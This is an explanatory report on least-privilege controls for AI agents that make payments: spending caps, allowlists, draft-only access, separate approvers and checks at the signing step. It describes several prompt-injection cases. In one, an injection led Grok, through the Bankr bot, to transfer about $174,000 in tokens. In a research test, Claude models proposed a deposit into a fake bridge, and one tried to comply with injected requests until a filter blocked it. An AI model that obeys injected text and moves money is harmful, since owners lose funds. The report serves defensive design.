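# Least-privilege design for AI agents that handle money: draft-only actions, separate approvers and limited payment credentials

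## How a payment is authorized, and what least privilege means for an agent that pays

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as search the web, edit files or send messages. A payment agent is one with tools for preparing or sending payments. People and companies use payment agents to shop online, pay suppliers' invoices and move cryptocurrency. Least-privilege design limits in advance how much money the agent can move, to whom and for how long, because the designer assumes that someone will eventually trick the agent or that it will make a mistake.

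The model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "transfer 500 dollars to account X". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The model receives a list of tools and emits a call, the program that hosts the model executes it and returns the result, and the model may then make another call. For a payment, the host program attaches a credential, such as a card number or a cryptographic key, and sends the request to a bank, a card processor or a blockchain. The bank receives a valid credential and an instruction, but it normally cannot see the conversation or documents that led to the instruction.

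That gap leaves room for three kinds of failure. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow that person instead of its user. An agent that pays invoices is exposed to this because it has to read text written by strangers. The agent can also make an honest error, such as misplacing a decimal point, paying the same bill twice, or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Finally, a thief can copy the credential from a log file or a laptop and make payments without involving the agent. A better-trained model may resist injections and make fewer errors, but it can't prevent the misuse of a stolen credential. A limit that the bank enforces covers all three cases because it applies to the credential, whoever is using it.

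### Where a payment can still be stopped

The cost of a bad payment depends partly on its rail, the network that carries it, because rails differ in how long the payer has to undo a payment.

A card payment begins with authorization, in which the merchant sends the card details through the card network to the issuer, the bank that issued the card. Automated checks confirm that the card is valid, that the account is open and that it has enough money or credit, and the issuer then approves or declines the payment (Herbst-Murphy, 2013, *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*). MasterCard reported an average network response time of 130 milliseconds in 2012, which leaves no time for a person to think the purchase over. No money moves at this stage. The merchant later claims the final amount, a step called capture, usually by sending its bank a batch of claims at least once a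 day. The network sorts the claims and passes the details to the issuers (clearing), and then the banks exchange the money (settlement). In the United States, payments with a PIN combine authorization and clearing in a single message.

Days can pass between authorization and capture. *Place a hold on a payment method*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, gives a typical limit of seven days for online purchases, and four days and 18 hours for Visa charges that the merchant initiates. If the merchant cancels within that window or lets it run out, the customer's funds become available again. But the merchant decides whether to cancel, and a dishonest one will capture at once. Herbst-Murphy notes that issuers must honour claims that arrive on time. Merchants may also capture less than the authorized sum and, for certain online card payments, more.

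The payer can still dispute the charge after settlement. The online guide *Card Network Processing* defines a chargeback as a forced reversal that the cardholder's bank initiates. The payer has to notice the charge and make a case for reversing it, and the law on unauthorized payments affects who finally bears the loss.

In the United States, the ACH network handles slower, ordinary bank transfers such as wages and supplier payments, which banks exchange in batches. Until the payer's bank sends the batch, it may be able to pull a payment out. After that, the payer needs a reversal. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, says in *Reversals and Enforcement* that reversals are allowed only for a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, certain wrong dates and some payroll cases. The reversal must reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. Even then, the payer may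 not get the money back, because the receiving bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may send it back if the account holds too little, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024).

Paying the same bill twice is one of the errors on the list. A payment that an attacker tricked the agent into making is harder to classify, since it went to the account and in the amount that the instruction gave. The classification makes no practical difference if the attacker withdraws the money quickly. ACH also carries debits, in which the payee pulls money from the payer's account. For an unauthorized debit, the payer has a remedy that *Card Network Processing* treats as the equivalent of a chargeback, though with a much shorter window.

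Large, urgent transfers often go through Fedwire, the wire service of the US central bank. The Federal Reserve describes these transfers as immediate, final and irrevocable once processed, so an unwanted wire has to be stopped before the bank submits it.

A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. To send some, the holder of a wallet's private key signs a transfer and broadcasts it to the computers that run the blockchain, which add it to the shared record, typically within seconds or minutes. Until then, some blockchains let the sender try to replace the transfer with one that has a higher fee. Once the transfer is final, no bank can recall it, though the recipient can choose to send the tokens back. Some issuers, including Circle and Tether, can also freeze tokens at an address, but a freeze does not by itself return them to the payer.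 An agent that holds a wallet's private key can therefore decide on a payment and complete it without involving anyone else.

### Least privilege and three related ideas

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, credits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder with formalising least privilege in 1975. Their rule is that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. An agent that reorders printer paper may need to pay one stationery shop 200 dollars a month, but it does not need access to the company's main account. The rule limits the damage from an accident, and it shortens the investigation afterwards because fewer programs could have caused the loss.

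Saltzer and Schroeder also described a principle they called separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident or deception opens the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. For a payment agent, any transfer above 1,000 dollars might need signatures from both the agent's key and the finance manager's.

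Separation of duty comes from business practice. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which the military needed, and had neglected the integrity of records, which commerce needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the parts of their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions (changes to the records only through procedures that keep them consistent) and an audit trail. Separation of duty divides the steps of a job among different people. A clerk who can both register a new supplier and approve its invoices can invent a supplier and pay it. Similarly, an allowlist of the only payees an agent may pay restricts the agent very little if the agent can add names to it. Banks apply separation of duty to payments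 through dual control, also called maker-checker, in which an initiator proposes a payment and a separate approver must agree before money moves.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost. Each check worked as written, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

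A payment agent can fail in much the same way. Suppose it has its owner's authority to pay, reads a supplier's message naming a new account, and requests a payment to that account. The bank confirms that the agent may make payments and sends the money. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content exploits the user's authority. They propose that software outside the model check each tool call when the agent makes it, to confirm that the right person delegated that particular action for that task, even if the agent holds a valid credential.

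Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a particular file and grants access to it. If the compiler had used one capability for its statistics and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, the user could not have redirected the output to the billing file. The nearest equivalent in payments is a credential tied to its payee. If a card number works only at the stationery shop, a message that names another account cannot cause the card to pay that account.

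Least privilege is now standard advice for agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make it the first of ten principles for managing the risks of agents in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting in May 2026. They say an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, the limits should change as the task changes, and any wider access should need explicit authorization. This is more demanding than a one-time grant of permissions. They find similar recommendations from government bodies in Singapore and China and from companies including OpenAI and Google. They call the principle one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus, but say it is not yet enforceable regulation.

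Noyan tried to measure how much the task-by-task version adds, using office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. The baseline gave an agent all 15 available permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, and the exposure score weighted the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the least risky. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced this score by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task required raised the reduction to 84.4%. But at the recommended setting, 21% of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. The score also counts those wrongly withheld permissions as reductions in exposure. The experiment suggests that limiting permissions by department still leaves much of the exposure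 in place, and that predicting what each task needs is still too unreliable to run unattended.

### How much can leave: a bound on the loss

Security engineers call the most damage a compromised agent can do with its access its blast radius. For payments, simple arithmetic puts a number on it. Let B be the balance the credential can reach, including any overdraft, credit line or money that arrives in the meantime. Let c be a spending cap that applies to each calendar period of length p, and let T be the time from the moment things go wrong until someone revokes the credential. Then

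loss ≤ min(B, c × (⌈T/p⌉ + 1))

where ⌈T/p⌉ means T divided by p, rounded up to a whole number. The extra 1 is there because T seldom starts when a period does. It can begin late in one period and end early in another, and each period it touches brings a fresh allowance.

If a credential has a cap of 1,000 dollars a day and its owner revokes it 36 hours after a thief gets it, the thief can spend up to 3,000 dollars, provided the account holds that much. Dividing 36 by 24 gives 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and the extra period makes 3. For example, a thief who gets the credential at 3 p.m. on Monday can use it until 3 a.m. on Wednesday and spend 1,000 dollars on each of the three days. If the thief got it at 9 a.m. on Monday, it would be revoked on Tuesday evening, and the loss would be at most 2,000 dollars.

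Even with very fast revocation, an attacker who has the credential for ten minutes around midnight can spend two days' allowance. A rolling cap, which limits spending in any 24-hour stretch, prevents this and lowers the 36-hour maximum to 2,000 dollars. Shorter periods also lower the maximum. The same budget spread evenly by the hour allows about 42 dollars an hour, and 36 hours can touch 37 clock hours, so the maximum falls to roughly 1,540 dollars. However, the agent can then no longer make any single purchase above 42 dollars.

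Caps on separate credentials add up. An agent with five cards, each capped at 1,000 dollars a day, can lose 15,000 dollars in those 36 hours, or the whole balance if the cards share an account that holds less. The owner needs a cap that covers all the cards together. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business that issues cards through Stripe can set a limit on a cardholder that applies across all of that cardholder's cards.

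The formula assumes an exact cap, but real caps are a little loose. Stripe's daily limits restart at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in California, so the period a limit covers may not match the owner's day. Its running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, long enough for software to send a burst of payments. A per-payment limit does not depend on a running total, so it is worth setting as well. Tips and fees added later can also push spending over a limit. Revoking a card blocks new authorizations, but a merchant that already holds one may still capture the money.

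### Three designs

With draft-only access, the agent fills in the payee and the amount, but a person must release the payment. In the formula, B falls to zero for anything the agent can do alone. The remaining risk is that the person releases a bad draft.

With a separate approver, the agent can submit a payment, but the payment waits until another party agrees. The approver must decide before a card payment is authorized, or before the bank or blockchain receives the instruction for an irreversible payment. A thief who steals only the agent's key still needs the approver's consent. Approval makes a bad payment less likely but doesn't limit its size. If the approver wrongly agrees, the loss can be as large as the balance or any cap allows. Many systems also exempt small payments from approval, so the owner still needs a cap for those.

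A scoped credential is a card number, token or key that works only for stated payees, amounts, times or purposes. The agent can still pay by itself, but the terms of the formula are smaller. A lower limit reduces c, an expiry date limits T even if nobody notices the theft, and a separate account with little money in it reduces B. On a card, the issuer enforces these limits at authorization by declining any payment outside them. A restriction on payees does not appear in the formula, which covers only how much money leaves. It still helps, because a thief gains little from a card that can buy only printer paper.

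An owner can combine the designs, for example by giving an agent a card capped at 50 dollars a day and having it draft any larger payment for a person to release. Over the same 36 hours, the owner then risks 150 dollars plus the amount of any bad drafts the person releases.

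## Two agents with open wallets: the Bankr and Lobstar Wilde transfers

In 2026, two agents working without a spending cap each sent cryptocurrency with a six-figure market value to a stranger. An attacker manipulated one, the payment bot Bankr. The other, Lobstar Wilde, made a mistake that nobody had induced, according to its operator. Cryptocurrency makes it easy to give an agent uncapped access to money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) notes that an agent in ordinary finance has to get through account opening, identity checks and an institution's permissions, whereas software can control a blockchain address without them.

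### The Bankr transfer

Bankr lets people trade and send tokens by asking in plain language, including in posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of those accounts belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users in public.

On May 4, 2026, Bankr reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an outsider. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the sequence, drawing partly on a statement by Bankr's team. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership NFT (a unique digital token), which switched on Bankr's full transfer functions for that wallet. A prompt injection then led Grok to publish a reply containing a transfer order for Bankr. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner, signed the payment and broadcast it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s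 crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports instead that the membership was already in the wallet when the attacker found it.

The headline figure of 150,000 dollars is approximate. BeInCrypto puts the value at the time of the transfer near 174,000 dollars, and CryptoSlate gives a range of 155,000 to 200,000 dollars.

The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, later said that about 80% of the money had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed this friendly account, calling the incident theft and saying the attacker had offered to return the 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. If so, the victims recovered the money because they could identify the thief, and they could not have counted on that beforehand.

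Bankr had seen this weakness before. Bankless reports that in March 2025 a user manipulated Grok to access about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in trading fees, and that Bankr announced it would stop responding to Grok. 0xDeployer says an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies, but the programmers lost that block when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

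### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* dates the launch to February 20, 2026, when Pash announced that he had given the agent $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token in the agent's name, LOBSTAR, and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and gave it to people who begged in replies to its posts on X.

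In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traces the loss to a crash. The name of one tool call exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every request that included the conversation, so Pash had to open a new session. OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. The new session loaded the agent's notes about its personality and tools, which did not mention that the wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading the old conversations, and it picked up the habit of giving tokens away but did not learn the wallet's balance.

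A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook its entire balance of 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought and sent them all to the stranger. ForkLog dates the agent's post about the mistake to February 22.

Pash puts the loss at about 450,000 dollars, SolanaFloor at 441,000, and the agent, in its post, at a quarter of a million. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for only around 40,000 dollars, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. The larger figures are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price that nobody could have obtained for all of them.

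Neither Pash nor SolanaFloor reports that the recipient returned anything. But the publicity set off a burst of trading in LOBSTAR, which earned fees for the agent's wallet. Pash says the wallet held more than $300,000 at the end of the day. Some traders suspected a stunt. Blockchain records show the sale but not why the agent sent the tokens, so the explanation rests on Pash's word. Pash at first suspected an injection, and he concedes that he knew the risks of a session reset but overlooked this one.

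### What the wallets lacked

Fixing the cause of one incident would not have prevented the other. Better memory might have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but the Bankr transfer did not result from lost memory. Ignoring Grok's replies would have stopped the Bankr attacker, but Pash describes no attacker in the Lobstar Wilde incident.

Bankr's membership rule let an outsider expand a wallet's powers by sending it an NFT. Anyone can send an NFT to a blockchain address, and the owner doesn't have to accept it. The blockchain security firm SlowMist criticised Bankr for granting high-risk permissions based on membership alone, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. Least privilege would leave that decision to the owner, through a channel that neither the agent nor a stranger can use.

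SlowMist mainly criticized Bankr for turning Grok's text directly into a transfer without verifying who wanted it. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Bankr could confirm that Grok's account had posted the order and identify which wallet to use. But Grok writes replies at the request of millions of strangers, so a post from its account is poor evidence that anyone entitled to the money wants to spend it.

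After the theft, Bankr pointed users to optional controls: limits on which internet addresses can use an access key, keys with fewer permissions, and a switch that turns off orders from X replies. Only the switch covers the route this attacker took, and someone has to turn it on. 0xDeployer said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Optional safeguards are of little use to a wallet without an administrator, so the defaults have to be safe.

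Both wallets also lacked an effective limit on payment size and any check on the recipient. This was the only fault they shared, and it can be fixed in the wallet itself.

### Limits at the signing step

A crypto payment needs a signature from the wallet's private key, so the owner can limit the agent's payments by controlling how it gets that signature. One way is to have a wallet company control signing. The developer guide for Base, the blockchain that carried the DRB transfer, describes services in which the agent requests a transaction but never has access to the key. The company's software checks the request against the owner's rules, then signs or refuses.

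The other arrangement is a smart-contract wallet, an account that is a program on the blockchain. The network's computers run the program whenever a transaction arrives. The owner can give the agent a session key, a temporary credential whose limits the program enforces.

Circle, the stablecoin issuer, offers agent wallets with spending caps per transaction, day, week and month (100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 dollars in its documentation's example). The owner can also restrict the wallet to an allowlist of recipients. The same list can govern approvals, which let another address withdraw tokens from the wallet later. Approvals need their own rule because a cap on transfers may not cover them, since no money moves when the agent grants one.

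The agent must not be able to loosen its own limits. Circle requires a one-time code from the owner's email before changing them, and Binance lets its agent read the current limits but accepts changes only in the Binance app. An agent that can read its owner's email might get past Circle's check.

Bankr now has comparable controls. *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of 500 dollars per transaction and 500 dollars in any 24 hours, plus an optional allowlist. According to its developer documentation, Bankr applies the limits just before broadcasting a transaction, whichever route the order took, and makes a new payee wait 24 hours by default. The support page is undated, but a working 500-dollar limit would have stopped the May transfer, so either Bankr introduced the limit afterwards or it did not cover Grok's wallet.

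A check of this kind compares the transaction's recipient, token and amount with values the owner has set, without using the agent's reasons as an input. Lobstar Wilde's session contained the false premise that 52 million tokens were worth 300 dollars, and Bankr's software processed Grok's reply as a genuine order. A cap would have blocked both payments without detecting either error. By contrast, the instruction to the model to "Make no mistakes" could only work if the model detected its own mistake.

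*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to compensate users after a loss. The company that provides the agent deposits money to back a promise, for example that the agent will never pay an unlisted merchant or exceed a set amount per payment. A fixed program then checks the record of the agent's tool calls for a breach, which counts even if a user deliberately tricked the agent into it.

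### What a 500-dollar cap would have left at risk

If each wallet had refused any payment that took its 24-hour total above 500 dollars, Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have failed, because a cap rejects an oversized payment rather than reducing it. The agent could still have made the gift it intended. At most 500 dollars could have left the wallet that day, about 0.1% of Pash's estimate of the loss. The uncertainty over LOBSTAR's value makes little difference, since even the 40,000 dollars that the recipient obtained is 80 times the cap.

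In the Bankr case, a series of smaller orders would also have yielded the attacker no more than 500 dollars in the first 24 hours, or 0.3% of the 174,000 dollars. Emptying the wallet at that rate would have taken 348 days. If the cap restarts at midnight, a short attack spanning midnight could take up to 1,000 dollars. Membership must not raise the cap, or the attacker's gift of a membership would have removed this obstacle as well.

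The cap also has to count every token in the wallet. Pash may have thought the most he could lose was the $50,000 he put in. Strangers then added tokens with a market value about nine times as large, and a cap that counted only SOL would not have stopped the agent from sending them all. A dollar cap also depends on token prices, which may be missing or wrong for obscure tokens. While a limit is on, Bankr refuses any transaction it cannot price.

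### A wallet test with two Claude models

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested agents and wallet limits together on a local copy of a blockchain, with no real money at stake. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of the smaller Claude Haiku, each attempted the same ten tasks once, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the ten tasks contained an injection.

The models resisted most of the injections. Both ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange. When a price tool's output included a demand for a bogus fee, Opus made the trade without paying it and Haiku declined the whole task. Opus also refused a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported trying to comply with both, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the tool calls before they reached the wallet.

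Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge after reading documentation that contained the injection. A bridge is a service that moves assets between blockchains by taking a deposit on one and releasing the equivalent on the other. An allowlist blocked the deposit because the bridge's address was not on the list. In a scripted version of the same attack, an AI reviewer approved the deposit every time, since the request looks just like one for a deposit into a real bridge.

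Ghosh's own system also refused the deposit, but it did so by simulating the transaction and checking its effect on the wallet. Except for payments to approved payees, it refuses any transaction that would lose the wallet more than 3% of the value sent out, plus 25 dollars. A trade passes because the wallet gets back something of nearly equal value. A 10,000-dollar deposit in a fake bridge is refused because the wallet would lose the full amount, and the rule allows a loss of only 325 dollars.

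The result shows that a capable model can propose a harmful payment that a simple list would stop, but twenty episodes, with one run per model and task, are too few to estimate how often this happens. Ghosh also told the models they were working on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful.

Ghosh ran a larger set of 260 scripted scenarios without a live agent. The allowlist prevented 71% of the 140 harmful ones. It missed 40 of the 50 scenarios in which an attacker changed something after the check, for example by raising a token's transfer fee just before the payment went through. Ghosh's system attaches conditions to the transaction, such as a minimum amount the payee must receive, and a smart-contract wallet cancels the whole transaction if they aren't met. No attacker gained anything against this system in the same 50 scenarios.

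The defence did much less well against a crooked exchange that took about 1.8% of each trade, which the 3% rule allows. The total budget of 5,000 dollars per session limited the loss, so the attacker got at most 4,760 dollars, compared with as much as 10,800 from an unprotected wallet. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so the percentages may not carry over to other attacks.

### New payees

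Allowlists and caps can block honest payments. An allowlist refuses the first invoice from each new supplier, and it would have interfered with Lobstar Wilde's routine of paying strangers. On the day of the mistake, the agent also paid three people $500 each for completing small tasks outdoors. A $500 daily cap would have allowed at most one of those payments, and none if the intended $300 gift had gone first.

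Ghosh's scripted scenarios give some idea of how often these controls block honest activity. The allowlist passed only 83% of the 120 harmless scenarios, refusing honest activity that it did not recognise. Ghosh's system passed 97.5%, including every trade on an honest exchange that was missing from the list. It can be more flexible with trades because the wallet receives something in return at once. That does not help with a new supplier, whose goods do not arrive in the wallet, so the system still needs a list of approved payees for ordinary payments. It also refuses genuine bridges until the owner approves them. In a separate run of 200 ordinary transactions, the session budget blocked nine because routine fees and price movements had used it up.

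A spending limit can require the owner's confirmation instead of blocking the payment. Braavos' *How do I enable the Daily Spending Limit?* describes a wallet that requires a second confirmation when a payment exceeds the owner's threshold. Under such a rule, Pash could have approved the three 500-dollar payments and would have had a chance to notice a gift of 52 million tokens. An owner can also let the agent pay unlisted recipients from a small separate allowance, which suits an agent that gives money to strangers better than a list of approved recipients does. For suppliers, a waiting period like Bankr's delays the first payment by a day and gives the owner time to spot a payee that should not have been added.

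The owner decides how often the wallet requires a person's approval. human.tech's *Policy Controls* suggests a daily limit of 50 to 100 dollars for an agent that moves savings between crypto investments, with a person approving anything that looks high-risk. For maximum security, it recommends a limit of zero, so that the agent can only propose transactions and a person must approve each one.

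## Draft-only access: an agent prepares invoices, a person releases the money

Some business bank accounts also let an agent propose payments that only a person can release. The agent does the slow work of reading invoices and filling in the payments.

*Meow's AI Agent Banking Security Architecture* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes three levels of agent access at Meow, a US financial technology company whose accounts run on Grasshopper Bank's services. An agent with read-only access can check balances, transactions and statements. With request-to-spend, the default, it can also prepare ACH transfers, wires and foreign-currency payments, but a person must approve them. Under full autonomy, which the owner has to switch on, payments go out immediately. Each agent has its own key, so the owner can revoke the invoice agent's key without stopping the bookkeeping agent. This description comes from Meow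 itself and doesn't show how well the controls work.

### From invoice to payment

Crawford (2026), in *The Permissions Model for Agentic Banking*, follows a $4,000 payment to a supplier called Acme through Meow's system. In a typical accounts department, the agent would first read Acme's invoice and match it to an order. The agent then sends Meow's server a tool call containing the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. The server checks that the agent's key is valid, that it permits this kind of payment and that the amount is within its cap. It then looks up Acme in the vendor master file, the customer's list of suppliers and their bank details, and checks whether Acme's details have changed since the last payment. If the payment needs approval, the server notifies a person and holds the request until that person agrees, before passing it to the software that moves the money.

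Meow's documents differ on which payments need approval. Arvanaghi says every transfer needs it under request-to-spend. Crawford says the server holds a payment only if it exceeds the owner's threshold, goes to a new supplier or follows a change of bank details, so a small payment to a familiar supplier could go out without review. A later guide, *Inside the Meow MCP Server* (Crawford, 2026), says that agents' ability to initiate payments is off by default, so payments wait for approval. It also says in one place that card issuing is off by default and in another that it is on. Another Meow page says the company's public information does not describe permissions for autonomous agent payments. An owner should test the account, for instance by having the agent request a one-dollar payment to a known supplier and checking that it waits for approval.

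Mercury, which provides business accounts, lets AI tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Mercury says a connected tool can request a payment to an existing recipient, but a person has to approve it in Mercury, even if the customer's own policy would not normally require approval. The tool also cannot create recipients, according to Mercury's list of supported tools.

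The two companies divide the powers as follows.

| Power | Meow | Mercury's connection for AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Read balances and transactions | Any agent key | A connection with read permission |
| Queue a payment | A key with request-to-spend | A connection with payment-request permission |
| Release a payment | A person, unless the owner has relaxed the approval rules | An eligible approver, in Mercury |
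| Pay someone new | The agent can ask, and the payment waits for approval | A person must first add the recipient |
| Widen the agent's powers | The account holder | A user, by authorizing the connection again |
| Cut the agent off | Any person on the account | A user, from the dashboard |

A draft-only limit is safer in the agent's key than in its prompt. If the key can pay and only the prompt tells the model to stick to drafting, an injection in an invoice might override that instruction. As Arvanaghi (2026) writes in *Spend Controls for AI Agents*, "Prompts are instructions, not permissions." If the limit belongs to the key, a tricked agent can still request the payment, but the server will refuse or hold it, as it would for a thief who had copied the key.

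Meow checks those limits when a payment request arrives, not when it issues the key, so the agent does not need a new key when a limit changes. In Crawford's example, the owner lowers a cap from $50,000 to $10,000 at 11:00, and the new cap applies to a request made at 11:01.

### A real supplier with a new bank account

Criminals were diverting invoice payments long before companies had agents. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a business contact or takes over a contact's email account to obtain a payment. The FBI puts reported losses in 2025 at 3 billion dollars, second only to investment fraud, while CyberScoop reports almost 3.05 billion, most of it sent by wire. The total includes other scams, such as fake orders from a chief executive, so payments diverted by changing bank details account for only part of it.

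Suppose a furniture supplier, Northgate, has delivered 80 chairs at $230 each. A criminal who controls Northgate's email account sends the customer the real invoice for $18,400, but with the bank account number changed.

The customer's agent starts with a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and the invoice. The order and the invoice show the same price, and all three documents list 80 chairs, so the invoice passes. The match would have caught a bill for chairs that nobody ordered, or for 100 chairs when only 80 arrived. It doesn't catch the new account number, because orders and delivery records don't normally include one.

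The vendor master file lists an account for Northgate ending in 4471, which the customer has paid before, while the invoice gives an account ending in 9026. If the agent copies the number from the invoice into the draft, the payment will go to the criminal. If the bank takes the number from the file, as Meow does, or permits payments only to existing recipients, as Mercury's connection does, the payment will go to Northgate. Even if the approver doesn't notice the discrepancy, the criminal then gets nothing unless someone is persuaded to change the file.

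Mercury advises approvers to check the recipient, amount, payment method and timing. The supplier's name, the amount and the due date will still be right in a draft that contains the criminal's account number, so an approver who sees only those three details will release the money. A more useful screen would put the two account numbers side by side and show that the customer last paid 4471 in October and has never paid 9026.

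Suppliers do change banks, so the mismatch does not prove fraud. Someone has to call Northgate, using a number from the signed contract or from an entry in the vendor file that predates the email, because the number on the invoice might reach the criminal. Asking Northgate which account it uses is safer than reading out the new number and asking for confirmation. If Northgate says it has not changed banks, the approver rejects the draft. If it has, a colleague updates the file and the approver releases the payment to the new account.

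The call has to come before the release, because the bank may be unable to get the money back afterwards.

### Approval fatigue

A person who approves many drafts may stop reading them. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* identifies the main risk of human oversight as overly trusting users approving harmful actions without checking them. The best measurements come from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running commands. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a company report from March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%.

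The approval rate alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so people releasing their employer's money may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, the fall within a session is a concern for anyone approving a queue of 60 invoices. If approvers caught bad drafts as often as the testers caught bad commands, the fraudulent chair invoice would get through about six times in seven.

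Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may reflect ordinary disagreement about how to do the work. But the gap also suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more closely than a long series of small ones.

A company could therefore ask for fewer approvals. The bank might automatically release small payments to long-standing suppliers, up to a daily cap, and refer large sums, new payees and changed bank details to a person. Putting many drafts into one approval may make the review less careful. Meow's *How the Request-to-Spend Model Works* suggests having the agent prepare payments for all outstanding invoices and present them as a single queue. That saves time, but if the approver can release the whole queue with one click, a bad draft is easy to miss among 40 good ones.

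Even attentive approvers can misread a confusing screen, as Citibank's staff did with the Revlon payment of 2020.

### False payees and later edits

A draft can already contain a false payee when it reaches the approver. Suppose an employee believed the fraudulent email and changed Northgate's entry in the vendor file. The file, the invoice and the draft would all show the criminal's account, so the approver would see no mismatch. The check Crawford describes, which compares the bank details with those used for the last payment, would flag the first payment to the new account. But if the approver releases that payment, the check won't flag the next one, because the details will match.

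The company should therefore call the supplier when someone proposes to edit the file, without waiting for an invoice. Under separation of duty, the person who makes the edit should not also release payments. Mercury's *Send Money* describes an invitation that lets recipients enter their own bank details, which reduces typing errors. The invitation would not help Northgate's customer if it went to the email account the criminal controls.

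Approvers also need information that has not passed through the agent. An agent that has read the fraudulent email might add a note to the draft that Northgate has confirmed its new account. Parkinson and colleagues argue that the explanation an owner sees should come from trusted facts held by the system that grants the permission, because an injection can control the agent's explanation. For a payment, the bank could show when the account number last changed, who changed it and how much money has gone to that account before.

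A correct draft may also change after approval. Suppose the approver agrees on Monday to a payment to Northgate that is scheduled for Wednesday, and on Tuesday someone edits Northgate's account number. If the approval records only the name "Northgate", the bank may send the money to the new account. The approval should cover the exact account number, amount and date, and a change to any of them should cancel it.

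Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend tying the approval to a digest, a short code computed from the full contents of the prepared action. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different digest, so the bank can detect the edit and refuse to pay. The digest has to cover the account number itself, because a reference to the supplier's entry in the file would not change if someone edited the entry.

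Fintoc, a payments company, offers something close to this. A person approves a set of operations on a form, and the agent must then submit exactly the details on the form. Each approved operation can run only once, and the approval expires after 15 minutes, so nobody can use an old approval to pay a bill twice. But some AI tools cannot display the form, and with those the agent carries out its operations without approval. It would be safer to refuse the operations in that case.

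### A send tool beside the draft tool

Draft-only access works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Mercury's API has one command that queues a payment for approval and another that sends it immediately. Mercury says the second command does not apply the company's approval rules. It accepts requests only from IP addresses the company has listed, which would stop a thief working from elsewhere but not an agent running on the company's own server.

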